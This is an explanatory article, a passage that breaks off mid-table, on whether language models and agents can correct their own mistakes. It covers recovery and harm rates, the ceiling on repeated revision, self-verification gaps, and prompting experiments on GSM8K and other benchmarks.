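# Self-correction by language-model agents and the limit set by the base model's competence

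## What self-correction is and how its gains are counted

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Self-correction means having the model look for mistakes in its own output and write a better version, without changing the model itself. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, divide the process into an initial response, feedback on that response, and a refined response. Their survey of work up to May 2024 found that the usual hope behind self-correction, that spotting an error is easier than avoiding it, held only for tasks where checking is unusually easy.

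Whether a model can correct its own mistakes matters most for agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It takes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result, and continues. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps on one task. The base model is the model inside the loop, as distinct from the prompts, tools and control code around it. If an agent makes a mistake at step four of a forty-step task and doesn't catch it, it builds the next thirty-six steps on that mistake. Unless someone supplies a better checker, the base model that made the mistake also has to find it.

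A school arithmetic problem shows what finding and fixing an error involves. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a transcript in which GPT-3.5 calculates the cost of gift bags for a party. Christina invites 16 friends, needs 0.75 bags per invited guest because a quarter of them will not come, and pays $2 a bag. The model subtracts a quarter of the 16 guests to get 12, then multiplies 12 by 0.75, so it counts the absences twice. It answers 9 bags and $18, but the correct answer is 12 bags and $24.

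To correct this, the model has to detect that 18 is wrong (detection), find the line that introduces the second discount (localization), and compute 16 × 0.75 × 2 = 24 (repair). The model, or the program around it, then has to choose which of the two answers to return. In the transcript, GPT-3.5 reaches 24 but locates the error in the wrong place. Its review marks as wrong the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is what the problem says. Repair can therefore succeed despite a wrong diagnosis, and it can also succeed when the model detects few of its errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured the abilities separately on the harder problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but it repaired 29% of its wrong solutions when a prompt told it to check each step and fix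 any errors.

The last step, deciding which version to keep, is easy to overlook if the program returns whatever the model wrote last. Another of the GPT-3.5 transcripts shows how a correct answer can be lost this way. Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, yogurts sell at 4 for 5 dollars, and the question is what Terry spends in 30 days. The model correctly answers 75 dollars. When prompted to find problems with its answer, it again calculates that the yogurt costs 2.50 dollars a day, but multiplies by 15 (the number of four-packs) instead of by 30 days, and replaces 75 with 37.50. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, accordingly treats revision as a policy with three options: keep the first answer, always accept the revision, or revise only where signals from the first response favor it.

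### Where the feedback comes from

Huang and colleagues use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision in which the model relies only on its own abilities. Both transcripts above are examples. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as the output of a program, a retrieved document or a critique by another model. Such feedback helps only if it bears on the error. A calculator would not have fixed the wrong solution to the problem about Christina's gift bags, because every multiplication in it was correct.

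Oracle feedback uses the correct answer itself. In the oracle experiments that Huang and colleagues reran, the model stopped revising once its answer matched the answer key, so it could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. A deployed agent has no answer key, and there would be little reason to run the model if it did. External and oracle feedback can be similar in programming, where a project's own test suite, which a working programmer would also have, is external feedback, but the hidden tests that a benchmark uses for grading are an oracle.

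Kamoi and colleagues point out that the measured gain depends on the quality of the first answer. If a system can search the web while correcting its answer but not while writing it, the gain may come from the search alone. The same is true of instructions that appear only in the revision prompt. To show that correction caused the gain, an experiment has to start from the best first answer that the available information allows.

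### The accounting identity

Revision can leave a right answer right, make a right answer wrong (the yogurts), make a wrong answer right (the gift bags), or leave a wrong answer wrong. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, call the recovery rate the "critique score" and report one minus the harm rate as the "confidence level". Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls the recovery rate correction and the harm rate corruption.

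Let p be the model's initial accuracy. A share p of the tasks starts out right, and revision loses a fraction of those equal to the harm rate. The remaining share, 1 − p, starts out wrong, and revision wins back a fraction equal to the recovery rate. Hence

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × recovery rate − p × harm rate

This is bookkeeping, with no theory of how models behave behind it, so it holds exactly for any model of any date on any fixed set of tasks. Revision helps when the right-hand side is positive, and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

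recovery rate > [p / (1 − p)] × harm rate

At p = 0.75 the multiplier is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so the recovery rate must exceed three times the harm rate. At p = 0.95 the multiplier is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, because out of 100 tasks the model has 5 wrong answers to fix and 95 right ones to lose. Reitich points out that, since the recovery rate can't exceed 100%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, guarantees a loss at this accuracy even if the model fixes every wrong answer.

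The multiplier explains why revising can help one model and hurt a better one. Yang and colleagues published both rates for models from 2023 and 2024. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports all four transitions for newer models, and the rates can be calculated from them by division.

| Model and test | Right at first | Harm rate | Recovery needed | Actual recovery | Change, in points | Source |
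|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 8.3% | 20.3% | 44.9% | +7.1 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 3.2% | 46.8% | 23.9% | −1.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 3.5% | 18.3% | 25.0% | +1.1 | Stav and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11.0% | 77.3% | 9.6% | 12.4% | +2.5 | Stav and colleagues |

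(BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks; HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam, consists of expert-level questions.)

GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama 3 8B did, but its accuracy still fell because it started with many more right answers. With Llama's two rates and GPT-4 Turbo's starting accuracy, the loss would have been about five points. This calculation is hypothetical, since a model's rates shift with the tasks and the prompt, but it shows why a gain at one baseline is a poor predictor of the gain at another.

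The row for Claude Haiku 4.5 is stranger. The model overturned more than three quarters of its right answers and came out ahead, because at 11% accuracy it had little to lose. After revision it was right on 12% of the questions it had first missed and on 23% of those it had first answered correctly. That looks more like a second guess than like correction, and the gain was not statistically significant. (Neither was Gemini's.)

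Large gains can also hide a good deal of harm. Zhang reports that Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K even though revision spoiled 19.1% of its initially right answers. By the identity, p was at most about 0.63, even if the recovery rate was 100%. The model could gain that much despite the harm only because its first answers were poor.

### What two totals can and cannot reveal

Many papers report only the accuracy before and after self-correction. Reitich shows how much can be inferred from such totals, using a result from Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4, as of August 2023, on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems. The model got 191 right at first and 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction.

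The totals show that right-to-wrong changes outnumbered wrong-to-right changes by eight, but not how many of each there were. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so self-correction repaired between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. The harm rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, while the recovery rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

At one extreme, the model fixes none of its mistakes and breaks 8 correct answers. At the other, it fixes all 9 of its mistakes but breaks 17 correct answers. The obvious remedy for the first model is better repair or no revision at all, while the second needs a better way of deciding when to leave an answer alone. The evidence for a loss is also stronger in the first case. A sign test gives the probability that a fair coin would split the changed answers at least this unevenly. That probability is about 0.008 for 8 losses and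 no gains, which is strong evidence of a loss, and about 0.17 for 17 losses and 9 gains, which is weak evidence.

Sometimes the procedure makes it possible to work out how many answers were repaired and how many were spoiled. In the oracle run, where the answer key decided when to stop, the same GPT-4 sample went from 191 correct answers to 195. That run never revised right answers, so it must have repaired exactly four of the nine wrong ones. This doesn't show that the intrinsic run also repaired four and therefore spoiled twelve, because the oracle run allowed up to two rounds and both runs generated answers with some randomness. Only a log of each problem before and after revision would show how many answers the intrinsic run repaired and spoiled.

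### Measuring reach and doubt

Coverage, also written pass@k, measures what a model can produce at all. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a given problem on a fraction s of its attempts, the chance that k independent attempts include a success is 1 − (1 − s)^k, and coverage is the average of that chance over all the problems. A problem that the model solves one time in ten yields at least one success in ten tries about 65% of the time. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one sample, and its coverage reached 56% with 250 samples. Software tests could pick out the working fixes. Without such a checker, someone still has to choose among the samples, so the share of problems actually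 solved can be lower than coverage.

Other measures capture a model's doubt about its answers. The model can state the probability that its answer is right (verbalized confidence), or a researcher can ask it whether its answer is correct and read off the probability it gives to the word "True" (P(True)). AUROC measures how well such a signal ranks answers. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

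A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Good calibration does not make a signal useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a predictor that always reports its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint of which answers are wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, a model that reports 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one is very badly calibrated but has an AUROC of 1. A cut-off between those two values would send every wrong answer, and no right one, back for revision.

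The break-even condition also shows how much a doubt signal helps, because revising only the doubtful answers means applying the condition to a group with a lower p. GPT-4's 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones give a multiplier of about 21. A signal with an AUROC of 0.8 might typically catch about 70% of the errors while also flagging a quarter of the right answers. The flagged group would then hold about six wrong answers and 48 right ones, which lowers the multiplier to about 8. This is a real improvement, but the standard is still demanding because, when errors are rare, most of the flagged answers are right even with a respectable AUROC.

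### Paying for the same number of tokens

Revision also uses extra computation, which can improve accuracy even without self-correction. In the GPT-4 experiment, a single round of self-correction took three calls to the model, compared with one for the first answer. Those calls could instead have been used for self-consistency, a method that makes fresh attempts at the problem and takes a majority vote over the final answers. Kamoi and colleagues require anyone who claims that self-correction beats other methods to compare it with strong baselines that use a similar amount of computation.

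*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It tests Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer; three rounds take seven calls. On 150 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.7% with Self-Refine, the same as with a single pass of step-by-step reasoning, but generated nearly five times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). A majority vote with the same number of tokens as Self-Refine scored 92.3%, so revision looks harmless next to a single attempt but falls 3.6 points short of a baseline that generates as much text. Mirzaei counted only the tokens that the models wrote, not those they had to reread, which if anything favors the revising methods.

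Revision can pass this test. *CoRefine* (2026), a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop refining, beat a 20-sample majority vote by 11.7 points on one set of competition mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and nearly the same number of tokens. Voting also needs short answers that a program can count. Two agents that fix the same bug will rarely write identical code, so for much agent work the right comparison is with a set of fresh attempts and some way of ranking them, using the same total compute as revision.

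### Three meanings of "bounded by the base model"

People who say that the competence of the base model limits self-correction can mean at least three things, and the remedies differ.

The limit set by the base model's competence may mean a limit on reach, in that a model cannot correct its way to an answer it never produces. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves a similar limit for sampling. As the number of samples grows, coverage approaches the share of problems on which the model has a nonzero chance of success, and never exceeds it. If reach is what limits an agent, even an oracle that marks every attempt right or wrong will not help. But nobody can observe that a chance is zero, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will fail 256 times in a row more often than not. A critique also changes the text that the model is continuing, so an answer that was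 missing from fresh samples may appear after it. Experiments are needed to determine whether revision does extend reach in this way.

Self-correction is also limited by recognition, when the model produces the right answer but fails to keep it, as with the yogurts. Bay and Yearick sampled 256 answers from Llama 3.2 1B for each of 500 competition problems. At least one answer was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. Choosing the most common answer involves no judgment by the model, so the gap shows how much better recognition could add, not how much of that gain a model can achieve. In Mirzaei's experiments, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were worse at picking the best of eight samples than a simple vote among them, and the 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as the vote. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected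 Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, looked only at errors on problems within each model's range and also concluded that detection limited correction more than repair did. Where this is true, a reliable checker would recover much of what is lost without changing the base model.

The remaining possibility is that models below some threshold of skill cannot use feedback at all, even when it is correct. Stav and colleagues suggest this may be true of Mistral Large on the word-guessing game Wordle, where it scored 0.018 out of 1 before revision and 0.003 after. But a model that bad at Wordle may never produce the right word, which would be a limit on the answers it can generate rather than on its use of feedback. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), in which models write logic programs and revise them in a loop, suggests a gradual improvement with skill more than a threshold. Revision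 raised average performance from 54.6% to 78.0% and helped weaker models too, though DeepSeek V3 needed more than five revisions on average and the stronger reasoning models made much better use of the loop. Clear evidence of a threshold would be a model that can sometimes solve a problem but, when correctly told where its attempt went wrong, does no better than if it had started again.

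## Theoretical limits on what a model can fix by itself

The accounting identity covers a single round of revision, but an agent can revise repeatedly. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that if the recovery and harm rates stay the same in every round, accuracy levels off at a value that depends only on those two rates, regardless of how accurate the first answers were.

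### The ceiling on repeated revision

If A is the accuracy before a round, the accounting identity gives the accuracy after it:

new accuracy = A × (1 − harm rate) + (1 − A) × recovery rate

Accuracy stops moving when losses equal gains, which means that A × harm rate = (1 − A) × recovery rate. Solving for A gives the resting point:

ceiling = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

Subtracting the ceiling from both sides of the first equation shows that every round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − recovery rate − harm rate. After t rounds, therefore,

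accuracy = ceiling − (1 − recovery rate − harm rate)^t × (ceiling − starting accuracy)

With a recovery rate of 0.20 and a harm rate of 0.05, the ceiling is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to it. A model that starts at 0.60 goes to 0.65, then 0.6875, and reaches about 0.75 after five rounds. A model that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.875 after one round and continues toward 0.80. "Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name for this value, which is the break-even point of the accounting identity. Revision helps models below it and hurts models above it. With the rates given earlier for GSM8K, the ceiling is about 88% for GPT-4 Turbo, which is below its starting accuracy, and about 84% for Llama 3 8B, which is well above its starting accuracy.

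The derivation assumes that the model's input is only the question and its latest answer, so its chance of fixing or spoiling an answer can't depend on the round. This assumption fails for an agent whose input includes its whole history. The derivation also requires all wrong answers to a question to be equally fixable, which Yang and colleagues don't state explicitly. A mistake in the last multiplication and a misreading of the problem both make an answer wrong, but a model may fix one far more often than the other. To extend the result from one question to a whole test, they also assume that the average rates of fixing and spoiling answers stay steady from round to round, which they checked on Llama 3 8B.

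In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from one round, used them to predict the accuracy curve, and compared it with five actual rounds. They used eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In their plots, the predicted and actual curves lie close together, and accuracy approaches the ceiling without passing it. However, they don't report the size of the error, and they ran only some of the 64 pairings of eight models with eight tests. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, is the only test they ran on all eight models. Their revision prompt simply asked the question again, so the fit may not carry over to prompts that ask for a critique.

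The prompt can move the ceiling a long way. When the researchers asked Llama 3 8B "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, the ceiling dropped below the starting accuracy and the model got worse round by round. They nevertheless conclude that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", which is more than the formula can support. It puts the ceiling wherever the two rates put it, and their own example shows that the rates depend on the prompt. (Whether training can raise the ceiling is a question for experiments, taken up later.)

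*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion from the same equations. If the recovery rate exceeds the harm rate at all, the ceiling is above one half, so a long enough run spends most of its time on correct solutions even if the model checks its work badly. This helps with a single hard question, because a majority vote over many long runs would tend to be right. However, progress toward the ceiling can be slow. With a recovery rate of 0.02 and a harm rate of 0.01, the ceiling is two thirds, but accuracy takes about 23 rounds to get halfway there from its starting value.

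### Questions that never recover

A perfect verifier, like the answer key in the oracle experiments, reduces the harm rate to zero, and the formula then gives a ceiling of 100% for any recovery rate above zero. Yang and colleagues state this as a corollary and report that their experiments confirm it. The corollary holds for a single question, but it fails for a set of questions if the model can never fix some of them.

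Suppose every answer starts out wrong, and the model has a recovery rate of 0.4 on half of the questions and 0 on the other half. A researcher who measured only the first round would see the average rate, 0.2.

| Rounds with a perfect verifier | Accuracy predicted from the average rate | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

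The prediction fails because fixable questions leave the pool of wrong answers while unfixable ones stay. The measured recovery rate therefore drops from 20% in the first round to 15% in the second and under 11% in the third. The average is also misleading when the verifier is imperfect. With a harm rate of 0.05 on all questions, the average recovery rate implies a ceiling of 80%. But accuracy settles at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%, on the fixable half and at zero on the other half, so the true ceiling is 44%.

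With a perfect verifier, the coverage limit has an exact form. If a model first answers a question correctly with probability s, and fixes a wrong answer with probability r in each round, its chance of solving the question within t rounds is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)^t. When a revision is no better than a fresh attempt, r equals s, and this is the formula for coverage with t + 1 samples. Revision gives a better chance than sampling the same number of answers only if seeing the wrong answer makes r larger than s. If both are zero, no number of rounds helps.

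Arguably, no recovery rate is exactly zero, because a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability. This matters on multiple-choice tests, where the right option is always on the list. Yang and colleagues computed their multiple-choice results from the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, so every question eventually recovers. But in open-ended work, if the hopeless half of the questions had a recovery rate of one in ten thousand per round, the limit would formally be 100%, yet a hundred rounds would recover only about 1% of that half.

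Another of their tests can't detect the problem, though it seems like it should. They planted first answers for Llama 3 8B so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and accuracy always converged to the same value. But if the model sometimes changes a right answer to a wrong one on a question and never does the reverse, it eventually gets that question wrong whatever its first answer was. Accuracy on a set full of such questions would therefore also converge to a single value.

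Some direct evidence suggests that models recover from some errors more readily than others. Li ran up to three rounds of reflection and found that a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round, then made no further progress. Had it corrected 20% of the remaining errors in each round, it would have reached about 49% by the third. GPT-3.5 kept improving and reached 68%. Li attributes the difference to the kinds of error each model made, because 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, whose remaining errors more often lay in the set-up or the logic. Reitich found a related problem when models solved arithmetic expressions of varying depth again after seeing a worked solution. When the mix of depths changed, rates pooled over all the expressions could mispredict accuracy, and separate rates for each depth reduced the average prediction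 error.

### Revising only below the ceiling

If revision helps below the ceiling and hurts above it, a system should decide for each question whether to revise. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to make this decision. The system revises only if the model's chance of answering correctly at the first attempt is below recovery / (recovery + harm), with a margin for error. *MarkovScale* also calculates how many rounds are needed to reach a chosen level of confidence, so that the system can stop early.

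The test of the underlying prediction used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model from 2025. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the predicted final accuracy was off by 2.88 points on average. The error was at most 0.1 points on three benchmarks and averaged about seven points on the other two. The close matches may also be weak evidence, because gains and losses balance once accuracy has settled, so rates counted over a long run will reproduce that run's accuracy almost by definition. Predicting accuracy on new questions from rates measured on old ones would be a harder test.

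The rule needs rates for individual questions. Wang and colleagues trained small networks to predict them, found the predictions too unstable, and used averages for each benchmark instead. This brings back the problem of questions whose wrong answers the model never corrects. A program following the rule will keep revising its answer to such a question, because the first answer had a low chance of being correct. This does little damage to accuracy, but it wastes tokens.

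In experiments, MarkovScale did better than unrestricted revision. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.9% with the rule and early stopping and 88.4% without them. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, was tested on 500 competition problems. Unrestricted revision for up to 64 rounds lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 93.8%, while MarkovScale raised it to 96.6%. But most of these systems use a separately trained reward model to score each answer, so the gains don't show what a model can do alone. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, QwQ-32B did better still with plain parallel sampling and an outside verifier, scoring 97.5% compared with at most 90%.

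### How much a model gains from its own judgment

The ceiling formula takes the two rates as given and does not address whether a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this ability with the generation-verification gap. The model answers a question many times, scores each answer, and discards those with low scores. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

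Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of its attempts, and its self-check passes 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 54 right and 20 wrong ones pass. Accuracy among these is 54/74, or 73%, so the gap between this and the original 60% is 13 points. If the check passed right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero however strict the check was. A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, it is 13/40, or about a third.

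Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from pretrained models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, released up to 2024. On GSM8K and a harder mathematics test, the smallest models, such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, gained nothing from nearly all the checking methods. When models reasoned step by step before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. They conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that compute, at a different rate for each family. The plain gap follows no such trend. Filtering answers by the probability of the word "Correct" gained 5.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model and 2.4 for the 72-billion one, which had fewer errors to remove.

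Experiments in which one model checks another's answers explain part of this. Checking improved the same answers more when the checker was stronger, but a given checker improved answers less when they came from a stronger model. As a model improves, it therefore gets better at checking, while its remaining errors get harder to find. In these experiments, the first effect was larger, relative to what was left to fix. This result comes from pretrained models on mathematics, and the trend was noisier in instruction-tuned models.

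The gap also differs greatly by task. A task can be easy to check in principle but still too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a finished four-by-four sudoku grid, for example, only requires looking for repeated digits, but Qwen-2 7B gained nothing from checking its own grids. Qwen-2 72B was right on 8.8% of its attempts, and filtering them raised its accuracy by 17 points, nearly tripling it.

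On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the gap stayed below one point for Qwen-2 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and that checking adds little in either case.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it, and this gap usually closed with more training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on real facts. For obscure facts, they could neither produce nor recognize the answer. For somewhat better documented facts, they could recognize the answer more reliably than they could produce it, and for well-documented facts they could do both.

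GPT 5.4 with low reasoning effort gave the right final score for about half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. When Davidson and colleagues proposed scores to the model, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. More reasoning effort did not close this gap between recalling scores and checking them.

Davidson and colleagues did not test whether GPT 5.4 could correct half-remembered scores by filtering its own guesses, so their result is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding of no gap. If the model had an even chance on every game and judged its own guesses as well as it judged the proposed scores, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But it may instead know half of the games perfectly and have no chance on the rest, in which case filtering would not help. It may also accept its own wrong guesses more often than wrong scores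 that someone else made up. Davidson and colleagues did find that after training had replaced an old fact with a new one, models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted both as true, which would mislead a self-check.

### Sharpening

Filtering can raise accuracy even though it adds no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the gain as "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one". On their account, a model may already favor a good response but have trouble finding it.

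Computing the probability of a response that is already written is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the most probable one in the worst case. Choosing the most probable word at every step can miss it. For example, a model might begin its response with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A, it is equally likely to continue in any of ten ways, and after B, it always continues in the same way. Each response that begins with A has a probability of 0.06, and the one that begins with B has a probability of 0.40, but a program that chooses the most probable first word would choose A.

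Sharpening shifts a model's output toward the responses that the model itself rates highest. The rating could be a written critique or a stated confidence, but the proofs by Huang, Block and colleagues use the probability it assigns to the whole response. One simple method is to draw many responses and keep the most probable. With 50 draws, this often beat word-by-word selection in trials with seven models on six tasks. Training can then build the result into the model, so that it needs fewer draws.

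The number of draws a model needs to find its top-rated response depends on how often it already produces that response. If the probability is 1/20, it needs 20 draws on average. Huang, Block and colleagues average this number over all prompts and call the result the coverage coefficient. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of draws at least proportional to the coefficient. As the probability of the top-rated response approaches zero, the required number of draws grows without limit.

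Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can escape this dependence, but the proof assumes that the family of models has additional structure and that probabilities stay above some minimum. Exploration can thus make a rare response easier to find, but the proof does not show that it can reach a response to which the model assigns zero probability.

All of this assumes that the response a model rates highest is a good one. When that response is wrong, sharpening makes the model wrong more consistently. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives an example in which a model becomes more certain without becoming more accurate. The model starts by giving each of two answers a probability of 50%. Its first reasoning step raises one of them to 90%, and that answer is equally likely to be the right one or the wrong one. The step always makes the model more certain,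 but on average it lowers the log probability the model gives to the right answer.

### Critics with the same blind spots

An agent can make up for unreliable self-critique by running ten critiques and trusting an answer that passes all of them, provided the critiques err independently. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) proves a bound for critiques whose errors are not independent.

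Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. All 80 right answers look fine to the model, but so do 12 of the wrong ones, and only 8 look off. Each time the model critiques an answer, it always approves one that looks fine and approves one that looks off half the time. After one approval, an answer has an 80/96, or 83%, chance of being right. After ten approvals the chance is 87%, and further approvals can't raise it above that because the 12 wrong answers that look fine always pass. Treating the ten approvals as independent evidence would give about 97%.

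Brilliant states the bound in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Z stand for whatever the model and its critic share, which in the example is how the answer looks. If the critiques depend on the answer and on Z and have no other connection to correctness, then together they carry no more information about correctness than Z does, however many there are. In the example, settling which answers are right would take 0.72 bits. One critique supplies about 0.10 bits, and an unlimited number supply 0.21.

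A related limit depends only on how often a critic approves wrong answers, which researchers can measure directly for any model and task. If the critic approves 99% of wrong answers, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If it approves 65% of them, the maximum is about 1.54.

Brilliant acknowledges that the bound depends mostly on the assumption about Z. One can always define Z after the fact so that it explains every failure, but then the bound rules out nothing. To make the bound informative, someone would have to specify the blind spots in advance, for instance with a fixed list of error types, and show that they reveal little about correctness, which nobody has done for a working system.

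The limited evidence is mixed. Brilliant cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so even a critic from another company may share many of a model's errors. But Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking a model to check itself overlapped only partly. With Qwen-2 72B, three kinds of check gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points each, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gained 3.7. Varying the check seems to catch some errors that a single method would miss, though such a modest gain is also consistent with many blind spots remaining.

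A proof checker or a test suite isn't subject to the bound because the model's blind spots don't affect its verdict. Brilliant also recommends, as a rule of thumb, giving the answer to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the original reasoning. However, the copy has the same parameters, so it may have the same blind spots.

### Missing information and missing computation

The data-processing inequality seems to limit every kind of self-correction. Under this general theorem, processing data cannot add information about whatever the data came from. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to any model that maps an input to an output, concluding that the output can't carry more information about the correct answer than the input does.

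*Probe Before You Preach* (2026) considers a tutor who tries to work out a pupil's misconception from one wrong answer. If two misconceptions would produce the same answer, that answer doesn't settle which one the pupil has. The paper proves that a chain of reasoning based only on that exchange adds no information, however long it is. The tutor could learn more by asking the pupil another question.

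A mathematics problem is different because its statement already determines the answer. The number 8,051 has only one pair of prime factors, so someone who knows the number needs no more information to find them, only computation. The inequality therefore allows 100% accuracy and places no useful limit on self-correction. Checking an answer may also take much less work than finding it. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding the two factors takes a search. A model that can multiply reliably can reject its own wrong guesses without outside help.

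This reply doesn't refute Brilliant, whose bound explicitly excludes critics that can use the problem statement to test the answer. The question then becomes whether a given model can do that. Checking also isn't always easier than solving. In the problem about Christina's gift bags, the only obvious way to check a total of $24 is to solve the problem again, and a model that misread it the first time may misread it again.

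Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* that extra computation can help a model even when it receives no new information. They took failed attempts at mathematics problems by pretrained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, cut each attempt off partway, inserted a stock phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. The phrase was the same for every problem, so it carried no information about any of them. Without the phrase, some attempts cut off early still reached the right answer, but almost none of those cut off nine tenths of the way through did.

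Writing out a doubt changes what a model computes next, but it adds no information that the text lacked, because the model's internal state is itself a product of the text so far. Kim and colleagues therefore can't be strictly right to interpret their result as the release of hidden information, in which the model has doubts that have no effect until it writes them down. They also inserted the phrase only into attempts they knew had failed, which required an answer key and meant they could not measure how often the phrase spoils correct attempts. That harm could be considerable, because when four reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families raised doubts unprompted and acted on them, only 24% of those doubts, on average, concerned a line of reasoning that was wrong.

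An agent can fail because it hasn't fully used the information it has or because it lacks information it needs. If it has read the file that contains a bug, a second look or a quick check may be enough to find the bug. If the cause of the failure appears only in a log that it hasn't opened, rereading its own reasoning can at best lead it to open the log.

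## Prompting experiments with no outside information

The most direct way to test whether rereading helps is to show a model its own answer and ask for a better one, adding no other information. In 2023 several teams reported large gains from such prompts. In Self-Refine, a well-known method by Madaan and colleagues, the model repeatedly critiques and rewrites its answer. On CommonGen-Hard, which asks for a short text that uses every concept on a long list, Self-Refine raised the score from 44 to 67 with seven calls to the model.

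Huang and colleagues reran this experiment and noticed that the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the prompt for the first answer. With the original prompts, they measured a smaller gain, from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and Self-Refine's revision then lowered the score to 75.1. Much of the original gain therefore came from the fuller instructions in the feedback prompt.

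### Gains that came from the answer key

The gains that two other 2023 methods, RCI and Reflexion, made on reasoning tests came from oracle feedback. Huang and colleagues tested the same kind of revision with and without the answer key, for up to two rounds. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The models had to answer the HotpotQA questions from memory.

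| Model and test | First answers | With the answer key | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
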